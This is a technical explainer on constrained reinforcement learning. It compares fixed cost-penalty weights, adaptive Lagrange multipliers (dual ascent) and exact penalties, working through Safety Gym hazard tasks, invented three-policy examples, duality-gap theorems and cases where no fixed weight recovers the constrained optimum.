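# Fixed penalty weights and adaptive Lagrange multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning

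## A cost limit and two ways to enforce it with a weight

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, and limits how much of it the agent may incur. For a delivery robot, the reward might count parcels delivered and the cost might count collisions. A common way to train such an agent is to multiply the cost by a weight, subtract the result from the reward, and maximise what remains. Engineers can fix the weight before training, or they can let the training program raise it while the agent's cost exceeds the limit and lower it while the cost is below the limit. A weight adjusted in this way is called an adaptive Lagrange multiplier.

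The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine at the start and keeps it fixed. If trips pay enough, reckless driving can then be the most profitable policy. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead, and the fine rises until the car meets that rate.

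### A robot among hazards

In level 1 of Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, which comes from the Safety Gym suite, a robot has to drive to a goal on a flat floor. Each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. The floor has eight hazards, which are marked circles that the robot can drive across, and the shortest route often crosses them. At every time step the robot receives a reward proportional to how much closer it has moved to the goal (negative if it has moved away), plus a bonus on arrival. A separate cost signal is by default 1 for a step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the layout changes at random between episodes.

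A policy, π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return of a policy, J_R(π), is its average total reward per episode, and its expected cost, J_C(π), is its average total cost per episode. Many papers discount later rewards and costs by a factor γ for each step of delay, which changes the numbers but not the structure of the problem. The cost limit, d, is the highest expected cost allowed. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, set d = 25 in all its constrained experiments, so the robot could spend on average 25 of its 1,000 steps, or 2.5%, in unsafe contact.

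A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, a reward function, and one or more cost functions with their limits. With a single cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets every limit is feasible, and the feasible policy with the highest return is the constrained optimum. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the constrained MDP framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high, so safety is only one of the framework's applications.

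The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a robot that avoids every hazard in nine of every ten episodes and spends 250 steps in hazards in the tenth has an expected cost of 25 and is feasible. If that tenth episode is unacceptable, the task needs a stricter constraint, such as one that must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often enforce such constraints with external mechanisms such as safety filters, which check each action before the robot takes it.

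Reward and cost conflict in these tasks. Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 of them with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, once ignoring cost and once with an adaptive multiplier. Averaged over the tasks, the agents trained with the multiplier earned 24% of the return of those that ignored cost and had 2.6% of their excess cost over the limit. Some of the loss in return was necessary to reduce cost, but some reflects poor learning, since the constrained agents barely learned to move the four-legged robot.

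### Turning the limit into a weight

The standard device for moving a constraint into the objective is the Lagrangian, which is return minus the weight times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose λ has some definite value. The term λd is then the same for every policy and has no effect on which policy is best, so maximising L amounts to maximising J_R(π) − λJ_C(π). Both J_R and J_C are averages of sums over time steps, and the two sums combine into one:

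J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) = the expected sum over steps of (r − λc),

where r and c are the reward and cost of a single step. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc in place of r, and any standard algorithm applies to it unchanged. If λ = 0.2, each step the robot spends in a hazard takes 0.2 off its reward. A shortcut that crosses a hazard for five steps costs it 1 unit of reward, and the robot does best to take the shortcut whenever it gains more than that. The weight is in effect a price, in units of reward per unit of cost.

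The limit d no longer appears in this problem. An engineer who trains with λ = 0.2 has chosen an exchange rate between reward and cost, and learns only after training whether the robot spends 5 steps or 90 in the hazards. Ray and colleagues object to fixed weights partly because nobody can convert a desired level of safety into the correct weight and check it before running the algorithm. If the weight is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten gives a weight of 0.2 the effect that 0.02 had before, but does not change what a limit of 25 unsafe steps means.

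### Three policies and their frontier

The table illustrates the arithmetic with three invented policies. Policy A keeps well clear of every hazard and makes slow progress. Policy M takes some shortcuts. Policy B heads straight for the goal. The last three columns give each policy's penalised score, J_R − λJ_C, for three values of the weight λ.

| Policy | Return | Expected cost | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
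|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| M | 7 | 10 | 6.5 | **4** | 1 |
| B | 10 | 40 | **8** | −2 | −14 |

At λ = 0.3, for instance, M scores 7 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 and B scores 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2, so training with that weight should produce M. B has the highest score at λ = 0.05, and A has the highest at λ = 0.6.

All three policies lie on the return-cost frontier, which gives the highest return attainable at each level of cost, because no policy in the table has both a higher return and a lower cost than another. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the slope of the frontier measures how much return an extra unit of permitted cost would add. Going from A to M adds 5 units of return for 10 of cost, or 0.5 per unit. Going from M to B adds 3 for 30, or 0.1 per unit. These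 two rates are also the weights at which the best policy changes. B has the top score when the weight is below 0.1, M when it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and A when it is above 0.5.

With a cost limit of 10, A and M are feasible, B is not, and M is the constrained optimum. M also maximizes the penalized objective for any fixed weight strictly between 0.1 and 0.5.

The same range contains the optimal values of the multiplier, λ*, which minimize the highest attainable value of the Lagrangian. With d = 10, the Lagrangian is 2 + 10λ for A, 7 for M and 10 − 30λ for B. The largest of the three starts at 10 when λ = 0, falls to 7 at λ = 0.1, stays there until λ = 0.5 and then rises. Its minimum is 7, which is also the return of M. In any problem, this minimum is at least the return of the constrained optimum, because a feasible policy has J_C − d at or below zero, so its Lagrangian is at least as large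 as its return. Whether the minimum equals that return, and whether training at λ* then produces the right policy, depends on conditions that this example meets.

### Adjusting the weight during training

The basic adaptive rule is dual ascent. After each round of policy training the program measures the current cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. If cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises. If cost is under the limit λ falls, though never below zero, since a negative weight would reward the agent for incurring cost. The rule comes from the search for λ*. For the policy that is best at the current λ, the Lagrangian changes with λ at the rate d − J_C, so a step downhill moves λ in the direction of J_C − d. (The word "ascent" is left over from textbooks that state the original problem as a minimisation, which turns the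 search for the multiplier into a maximisation.)

Dual ascent is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Tibshirani's optimisation lecture slides, *Dual Ascent*, give it an economic interpretation in which several units share limited resources, each with its own price. A resource's price rises when the units together use too much of it and falls when they use too little. The rule is still the default in current work. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on teams of agents under a shared cost limit, gives the same update and calls it canonical.

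The table below shows the rule applied to the three policies, with d = 10, η = 0.02 and a starting multiplier of zero. For each row, we assume that training finds the best policy for the current multiplier.

| Round | λ | Best policy | J_C − d | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B | 40 − 10 = 30 | 0 + 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | A | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0.6 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | M | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0.4 |

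The first step overshoots, because a multiplier of 0.6 makes the robot more cautious than the limit requires. The second step corrects this, and the third leaves λ unchanged. With a step size ten times smaller, η = 0.002, the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.06 and then to 0.12, where it stops. Both runs end at policy M, though with different multipliers. Fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.06, which the multiplier passed through in these runs, would have produced A and B permanently, respectively.

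In practice, the program improves the policy a little, estimates the cost from a batch of recent episodes, and changes the multiplier once, rather than solving the whole problem anew for each λ. Because the policy and the multiplier keep changing in response to each other, the cost can oscillate around the limit, which is why some researchers use updates borrowed from control engineering.

A fixed weight is the same procedure with η = 0, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) observe in *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. In both approaches, the agent trains on r − λc. With η = 0, λ stays at its initial value, and the user specifies what they want only through that number. With η > 0, the user supplies a limit in the units of the cost itself, along with a step size and a starting value for λ. The updates can later correct that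 starting value.

The adaptive version still needs tuning. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page for OmniSafe, a widely used library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that the agent may earn little reward if the initial multiplier or its step size is large, and may violate the limit if they are small. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a badly chosen weight changes the problem being solved, whereas a badly chosen step size leads to a poor solution of the right problem. The distinction holds in the three-policy example, where both step sizes led to M. It is less reassuring when training has to stop before the multiplier has settled.

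Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed weight does not keep the agent within the limit during training, even if the final policy is safe. Dual ascent alone does not solve this problem. In the table above, the first policy has a cost of 40, four times the limit, and the multiplier starts to rise only because of that violation.

Some problems have no clear cost limit. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a fixed penalty may be the more natural choice when cost is a soft preference. The case for a limit is stronger when safety saturates, meaning that, as Ray and colleagues put it, reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A robot at that point should focus on its task, but a fixed weight still penalizes it for every remaining unit of cost.

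Anyone can read a good weight off the table in the three-policy example, but nobody has such a table for a real robot, and finding each point on the frontier takes at least one complete training run. Spoor and colleagues note that in theory an engineer who knew λ* could solve the constrained problem by training with it as a fixed weight, but they quote an earlier judgement that finding it "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". They also found no earlier benchmark that systematically compared adaptive multipliers with the best results a fixed weight can achieve. The evidence therefore needs to be checked for two things: whether adjusting the weight during training produces a better policy than the best fixed weight, and how much it helps to search for that weight within a single run when nobody knows it.

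## When theory says a fixed weight finds the constrained optimum

If training with a fixed weight finds the best policy for that weight, that policy also solves some constrained problem. Whether that problem has the limit the engineer wants depends on the shape of the return-cost frontier at that limit.

### Everett's theorem

This guarantee comes from operations research. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, studied how to divide limited resources among competing uses. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, restate the main theorem in a form that applies directly to policies. If a policy π_λ maximises J_R − λJ_C for some λ ≥ 0, then no policy with the same or a lower cost has a higher return, so π_λ is the constrained optimum when the cost limit equals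 its own cost.

The proof takes one line. Since π_λ has the highest penalised score, every other policy π satisfies

J_R(π) ≤ J_R(π_λ) − λ(J_C(π_λ) − J_C(π)).

If π's cost is no higher than π_λ's, the bracket is zero or positive, and J_R(π) cannot exceed J_R(π_λ). The argument holds for any return, cost and set of policies, so it applies to neural networks as well as to tables of actions. If training is imperfect but the trained policy's penalised score is within ε of the highest possible, its return is within ε of the best return of any policy whose cost is no higher.

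In the three-policy example, sweeping over the weights 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 produces B, M and A, which are the best policies for limits of 40, 10 and 0 respectively. An engineer whose limit is 25 learns that M is feasible and B is not, but the theorem does not guarantee that M is the best policy for that limit. By the inequality, any policy with a cost of at most 25 has a return of at most 7 + λ(25 − 10) for every weight λ at which M has the top score. The smallest such weight is 0.1, where M ties with B, so the return is at most 8.5, compared with 7 for M.

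Brooks and Geoffrion describe a search based on the theorem: choose a weight, solve the penalised problem, stop if the cost is close enough to the limit, and otherwise choose another weight. They note that in many practical problems no weight hits the limit exactly. (A weight of zero is a special case, since the best unconstrained policy is also the constrained optimum whenever its cost is at or below the limit.) Everett's abstract calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, but concedes that it may not find one. *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"* (1965), a letter to the same journal, disputes the label. It reports that in simple problems with a non-convex objective, each penalised problem was easy to solve, but there was no apparent way to combine the answers into a reasonable approximation of the required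 one. This objection does not contradict the theorem, because it concerns limits that lie between the costs of the solutions found.

### From a limit to a weight

Everett's theorem starts from a weight and finds a limit. Going from a limit to a weight requires an assumption about the frontier. Write F(c) for the highest return attainable with a cost of at most c. If F is concave, meaning that it never lies below the straight line between two of its points, then some straight line touches it at the limit d and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ* be the slope of that line. Every policy then satisfies

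J_R(π) ≤ F(d) + λ*(J_C(π) − d),

which rearranges to L(π, λ*) ≤ F(d). No policy has a higher Lagrangian at λ* than the return of the constrained optimum.

In a convex optimisation problem, the return is a concave function of the decision variables, the cost is a convex function of them, and the average of two permitted choices is also permitted. Averaging two choices therefore gives at least their average return for at most their average cost, which makes the frontier concave. Ramirez and colleagues accept that fixed penalties are principled in this setting if the correct coefficient is known. The constrained optimum then solves the penalised problem, and it is the only solution if the objective is strictly concave.

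Reinforcement learning does not fit this description directly, because return is not a concave function of the policy. For example, a robot might pass two junctions in a row and earn a reward of 1 only if it turns right at both. If it turns right with probability p at each, its return is p². A policy that always turns right has a return of 1, and one that always turns left has a return of 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives p = 0.5 and a return of 0.25, which is below the two policies' average return of 0.5.

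The problem disappears with a change of variables. Instead of action probabilities, consider how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Researchers call ρ the occupation measure or occupancy measure. In the junction example, averaging the two policies' frequencies gives those of a robot that turns right half the time at the first junction and every time it reaches the second. Ignoring discounting, its return is 0.5, exactly the average of the two policies' returns.

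In these variables, the CMDP becomes a linear program:

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

subject to Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d,

Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a) for every state s′,

and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here μ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The equations in the third line are conservation laws requiring that each visit to a state come from either starting there or moving there. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) call this the classical approach to finite CMDPs and trace it to Altman's 1999 book. In the policy recovered from the solution, the probability of action a in state s is ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ(s, a′) over all actions a′.

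The duality gap is the difference between the minimum over λ of the highest Lagrangian value and the return of the constrained optimum. Linear programs have no such gap. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman showed that the linear program for a CMDP and its dual have the same value under suitable conditions. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved the corresponding result for continuous states and actions. Their proof averages the visitation frequencies of the best policies for two different limits. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, so some policy has exactly the averaged frequencies, and its cost and return are the averages of those of the original policies. The frontier is therefore concave, and a standard theorem of convex analysis gives a gap of zero.

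In the three-policy example with a limit of 25, the best single policy is M, with a return of 7, but the minimum of the Lagrangian is 8.5, leaving a gap of 1.5. A mixture that picks M or B with equal probability at the start of each episode closes this gap, with a cost of 25 and a return of 8.5. In a CMDP, some ordinary policy has the same visitation frequencies as this mixture.

### Strict feasibility and neural networks

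The theorem of Paternain and colleagues has two assumptions: rewards and costs are bounded, and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. The second is Slater's condition, and it keeps the required weight finite. For any policy π̄ with J_C(π̄) < d,

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π̄)) / (d − J_C(π̄)),

where π* is the constrained optimum. To see why, note that with no duality gap the Lagrangian of π̄ at λ* cannot exceed J_R(π*), and rearrange. With a limit of 10, policy A gives a bound of (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5, which is the upper end of the range of optimal multipliers found earlier.

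If the limit is zero, no policy can be strictly below it, because costs here are never negative. There may then be no finite weight that enforces the limit. Suppose the highest return at cost c is 2√c. An agent trained with weight λ maximises 2√c − λc, so its cost is 1/λ². Raising the weight reduces the cost, but never to zero. This cannot happen with finitely many states and actions, because the frontier then consists of straight segments and any weight greater than the slope of the first segment is enough.

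Neural networks weaken the guarantee in a different way. The averaging argument needs a policy for every achievable set of frequencies, and a network of a given size cannot represent all policies. Paternain and colleagues measure the shortfall with a number ε. For any target policy, some setting of the network comes within ε of its action probabilities in every state, where the distance adds up the differences over all actions. The minimum of the Lagrangian over network policies then lies below the return of the true constrained optimum by at most

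(B_0 + ΛB) ε / (1 − γ),

where B_0 and B bound the size of the reward and cost per step, and Λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. For example, with B_0 = B = 1, Λ = 0.3, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1.3, in a problem where no policy can earn more than 100.

This result bounds a value, and it assumes a lot about the network. Training must still find the best network for each weight, or come close. Paternain and colleagues also point out that most policy networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot approximate every distribution. For instance, it cannot represent a policy that steers a robot either left or right around an obstacle but never straight ahead.

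They illustrate both points in a grid world where the short route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge and a longer one crosses a safe bridge. The agent has to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the program computed the best route for each multiplier exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. When it took a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly. Grouping the grid squares into larger blocks, with the policy forced to act the same way throughout each block, widened the gap. With very coarse blocks, the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

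Zero duality gap also depends on having a single, fixed model of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which the agent must allow for a range of possible transition probabilities. The gap falls to zero when the range narrows to a single value.

### Ties at the optimal multiplier

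With no duality gap, the maximum value of the Lagrangian at λ* equals the return of the constrained optimum. But training with λ* as a fixed weight may not produce that policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that every constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but that other policies may maximise it too.

The first part follows from two inequalities. Because π* is feasible, its Lagrangian at λ* is at least its return, and because the duality gap is zero, no policy's Lagrangian at λ* exceeds that return. So π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. If it is the only policy that does, a training run that solves the penalised problem must find it. In practice, an engineer therefore needs uniqueness as well as strong duality.

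With a limit of 25, the three-policy example fails the condition. At the optimal multiplier of 0.1, M, B and every mixture of them have a penalised score of 6, but only the equal mixture is the constrained optimum. Training with a weight of 0.1 could therefore end at M, which earns 1.5 units less return than the equal mixture, or at B, which exceeds the limit by 15. Changing the weight slightly makes either M or B score higher than the mixture.

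Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are widespread. Every unconstrained Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state, but constrained problems often require a policy that randomises. When they do, the randomised policy ties with a deterministic one at λ*, because fixing the weight makes the problem unconstrained. With finitely many states and actions and a single cost, the frontier is made of straight segments that meet at deterministic policies. The limit falls inside a segment, where policies tie, unless it coincides with a corner or is too loose to have any effect.

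A tie does more harm when the tied policies are further apart. Brooks and Geoffrion similarly observe that Everett's method gives good approximations when the available solutions lie close together along the frontier. If a robot has thousands of slightly different ways to pass a hazard, the frontier may have a corner near every limit, but if the robot can only choose between a bridge and a long detour, the nearest corner may be far away.

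The argument also doesn't require the policy to be unique. Several policies can have the same return and the same cost, perhaps because they differ only in states the robot never visits. By Everett's theorem, any maximiser whose cost equals the limit is a constrained optimum, so it is enough that all the maximisers at λ* have that cost.

### The multiplier as the slope of the frontier

An appendix on *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* describes λ* as the rate at which the best attainable value changes with the limit, which is the slope of the frontier at that limit. Economists call this rate a shadow price.

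Geometrically, maximising J_R − λJ_C amounts to drawing a line with slope λ and sliding it upwards until it last touches the frontier. Where it touches depends on the frontier's shape:

| Frontier at the limit | Weights that produce the constrained optimum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | Any weight between the slopes on either side | Three policies, limit 10: any weight between 0.1 and 0.5 |
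| Smooth curve | Exactly one weight, the slope at that point | F(c) = 2√c, limit 25: only 0.2 |
| Straight segment | None reliably, because policies tie | Three policies with mixtures, limit 25: all tie at 0.1 |

At a limit of 10, the frontier has a corner at M, where its slope drops from 0.5 to 0.1. A line with any slope between those two values touches the frontier only at M. No mixture can beat M, because a mixture's score is an average of its members' scores. A sharper corner widens the range of weights that work, so an engineer needs to know λ* less precisely.

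The endpoints of the range, 0.1 and 0.5, are optimal multipliers but poor fixed weights, because M ties with B at 0.1 and with A at 0.5. If a method returns a value of λ* but not its position in the range, using that value as a fixed weight may therefore not reliably produce M.

On a smooth curve, only one weight gives the constrained optimum, but the result changes gradually as the weight moves away from it. With the frontier 2√c and a cost limit of 25, a weight of 0.2 gives a cost of exactly 25 and a return of 10. A weight of 0.22 gives a cost of about 21 and a return of about 9.1, so the robot stays within the limit but is somewhat too cautious. A weight of 0.18 gives a cost of about 31, which exceeds the limit. Ramirez and colleagues observe that when any coefficient recovers the constrained solution, often only a single value does, which fits the smooth curve better than the corner.

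### Penalising only the violation

The methods so far charge the agent for every unit of cost, including cost that the limit permits. An alternative is to charge only for the excess:

maximise J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d).

The penalty is zero for feasible policies, and the objective again includes the engineer's limit. Although κ can stay fixed throughout training, the agent trains as if the weight were κ while the cost is above the limit and zero while it is below. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism of fixed penalties.

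Such a penalty is exact if its unconstrained optimum is also the constrained optimum. Milosevic and colleagues prove that this holds for convex problems whenever κ > λ*, given Slater's condition. Take any policy π that exceeds the limit. Then

J_R(π) − κ(J_C(π) − d) < J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ J_R(π*).

Every infeasible policy therefore scores less than π*, and the scores of feasible policies depend only on return. The proof uses convexity only to show that π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. In a CMDP, strong duality also shows this, so the proof holds there too.

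With a limit of 10, A scores 2, M scores 7 and B scores 10 − 30κ, so M scores highest for every κ above 0.1. There is no upper bound on κ, whereas an ordinary weight on cost had to stay below 0.5 to avoid producing A. The exact penalty also breaks the tie at a limit of 25. Moving from the equal mixture towards B adds 0.1 units of return and a penalty of κ for each unit of excess cost, while moving towards M only reduces the return. The equal mixture is therefore the unique best mixture of M and B for any κ above 0.1.

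The threshold λ* is unknown, but Slater's condition gives an upper bound on it, which is enough to choose κ. The best unconstrained policy, B, has a return of 10, so the constrained optimum has a return of at most 10. Policy A has a return of 2 and a cost of 0. With a cost limit of 10, λ* is therefore at most (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, and any κ above 0.8 is large enough. In principle, choosing κ takes only one unconstrained training run and one policy known to stay below the cost limit.

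Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to PPO in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their theorem covers the smaller constrained problem that the algorithm solves at each policy update, and requires κ to be at least as large as the largest multiplier. κ should be strictly larger, because an infeasible policy can tie when the two are equal. With κ = 0.1 and a limit of 10, for instance, B scores 7, the same as M.

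The kink in the penalty at the limit is essential. If the penalty is κ times the square of the excess, very small violations are barely penalised. In the example with a limit of 25, an excess of e adds 0.1e to the reward and κe² to the penalty, so the best policy exceeds the limit by 0.05/κ. That is 5 units at κ = 0.01 and still 0.05 at κ = 1, and only an infinite weight removes it. Zhang and colleagues criticise squared penalties for this reason. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) switches to a linear penalty close to the limit, so that a finite factor can return the policy to the feasible region.

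*P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) smooths the kink so that the agent receives a small penalty as it approaches the limit and is less likely to oscillate across it. The smoothed penalty increases by at most 1 per unit of excess, which is too little wherever λ* is greater than 1. Milosevic and colleagues found that the method's costs went far beyond the range of the other algorithms in their tests, and suspected that the missing coefficient was the cause.

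### Adding accumulated cost to the state

An exact penalty depends on the average cost over many episodes, so it does not break down into a reward for each step. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by adding the running total of cost in the current episode to the agent's state. While the total is within the limit, the agent receives its normal reward. The step that exceeds the limit incurs a penalty of κ times the whole total, and after that the penalty is κ times each further cost. With a limit of 25, the hazard robot's 26th unsafe step incurs a penalty of 26κ, and each later unsafe step incurs a penalty of κ. Standard algorithms can optimise this reward, and the agent can observe how much of its allowance remains.

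A sufficiently large finite weight makes the resulting policy feasible for the expected-cost limit. The theorem requires

κ ≥ (R_free − R_strict) / φ,

where R_free is the highest return without any constraint and R_strict is the highest return of a policy that never exceeds the limit in any episode. To find φ, take each policy's average cost while counting episodes that exceed the limit as zero, and subtract the largest such average from the limit. If some policy can use up the limit exactly in every episode, φ is zero and the theorem provides no finite weight.

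The theorem guarantees feasibility but not optimality, because the penalty applies to single episodes, while the original limit applies to their average. The robot that spends 250 steps in hazards in one episode out of ten, and none in the others, is feasible at a limit of 25, but it incurs an average penalty of 25κ per episode. A large κ rules out this behavior even if it is the constrained optimum. As κ goes to infinity, the method solves a stricter problem, in which no episode may exceed the limit.

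Jiang and colleagues also analyse a variant that penalises only each episode's excess over the limit. Its solution is optimal for a constraint on the expected excess, but the weight κ determines how much excess that constraint allows. An engineer who wants a particular level of expected excess still has to search for the weight that produces it.

### Why very large weights hinder learning

In theory, any κ above the threshold is exact, but this assumes that training finds the best policy. Large weights make that harder, so an enormous κ may not be the safest choice.

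The first problem is that PPO-style algorithms estimate a new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited, which introduces error. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error in the penalised objective grows in proportion to κm√δ, where m is the number of constraints and δ measures how far the new policy departs from the old one. If κ rises tenfold, δ has to shrink a hundredfold to keep this bound the same, so the policy must change in much smaller steps.

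Sampling noise adds to this. Suppose the robot's true expected cost is 24, but a batch of episodes averages 27. An exact penalty then applies at full strength. With κ = 5, the update will trade up to 5 units of return for a one-unit reduction in cost, even if λ* is 0.1, and the robot learns to stay well below the limit. The update also needs separate estimates of the cost and of how the cost changes with the policy. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between these estimates as a source of bias for both exact and squared penalties.

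Users of exact penalties therefore still have to tune κ. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) criticizes penalty methods for producing either overly conservative policies or persistent violations when they aren't carefully tuned. Zhang and colleagues found that rescaling the algorithm's estimates of reward and cost to a common range let one fixed κ work well across their tasks. They also offer a version that starts with a smaller κ and raises it during each policy update. Jiang and colleagues instead start with a high weight and multiply it by 0.95 whenever the worst recent episode is within the limit, until it reaches a minimum value.

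## Worked problems that no fixed weight solves

### A limit between two policies

Suppose the cost limit in the three-policy example is 20. Policy M has a cost of 10, which is under the limit, and policy B has a cost of 40, which is over it. The constrained optimum is a mixture policy that follows M with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 in each episode. Its cost is (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 40) = 20, and its return is (2/3 × 7) + (1/3 × 10) = 8.

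No fixed weight on cost reliably produces this mixture. B still has the highest penalised score at weights just below 0.1, and M has the highest just above it. At exactly 0.1, B, M and all their mixtures tie, as at a limit of 25. The right share of B depends on the limit (1/3 here, 1/2 at a limit of 25), but the limit doesn't affect which policy has the highest penalised score.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "scalarization fallacy" to fix the multiplier, even at its optimal value, and treat what remains as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Exact penalties avoid this fallacy because their objective still contains the constraint's limit.

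### Why a constraint can require randomness

Without a constraint, there is always an optimal deterministic policy, because choosing randomly between two actions cannot yield more reward on average than always taking the better one. With a limit on average cost, every optimal policy may be random, because the agent may be able to use the full limit only by taking a costly action some of the time.

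*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single state and two actions, X and Y. X earns a reward of 1 and Y earns nothing, but the agent must choose Y at least 70% of the time. The best policy chooses X with probability 0.3 and Y with probability 0.7. Because the constraint sets a minimum, the weight λ acts as a bonus for Y. X therefore scores 1 and Y scores λ, so the agent always chooses X if λ is below 1 and always chooses Y if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every policy has the same score.

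Larger problems usually need little randomness. *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) studies how to keep data fresh under an energy limit. Its first theorem shows that an optimal policy can be a mix of two deterministic policies. These differ in at most one state, and both are optimal at the same multiplier. Varying the probabilities in that state moves the average cost smoothly from one policy's cost to the other's. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states that with L constraints, the optimal policy may randomise in up to L states. This result assumes that each policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states.

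### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a task in which the optimal weights give no information about the optimal policy. A robot moves between three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2 it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0.

These requirements leave at most a third of the time for R0. It is therefore optimal for the robot to choose between its two available moves with equal probability wherever it is, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

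If fixed weights replace the requirements, the robot earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. The table shows the best long-run behaviour for every combination of weights.

| Weights | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Leave R1 or R2 immediately for R0 | Half the time in R0, too little left for R1 and R2 |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R1 | No time in R0 or R2 |
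| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R2 | No time in R0 or R1 |
| Equal and above 1 | Stay in either R1 or R2 | No time in R0, and none in one monitored place |
| One equal to 1, the other below 1 | Avoid the place with the lower weight | No time in that place |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Every policy has the same score |

Only the last row includes the optimal policy, but it also includes every other policy. The weights of 1 are still the optimal multipliers. With these weights, every policy earns 1 per step, and subtracting 1/3 for each of the two requirements gives a Lagrangian of 1/3, which equals the return of the constrained optimum. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that picking the optimal policy out of this set is as hard as solving the original problem.

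The policies that maximise the Lagrangian at λ* always include the constrained optima, but other maximisers can gain return by exceeding the limit, or lose return by staying below it. With a single cost, every maximiser at λ* satisfies

J_R(π) = F(d) + λ*(J_C(π) − d),

where F(d) is the return of the constrained optimum. With a limit of 20, this gives M a return of 8 + 0.1 × (10 − 20) = 7 and B a return of 8 + 0.1 × (40 − 20) = 10. When λ* is positive, the constrained optima are the maximisers whose cost equals the limit, and a fixed weight cannot enforce that condition.

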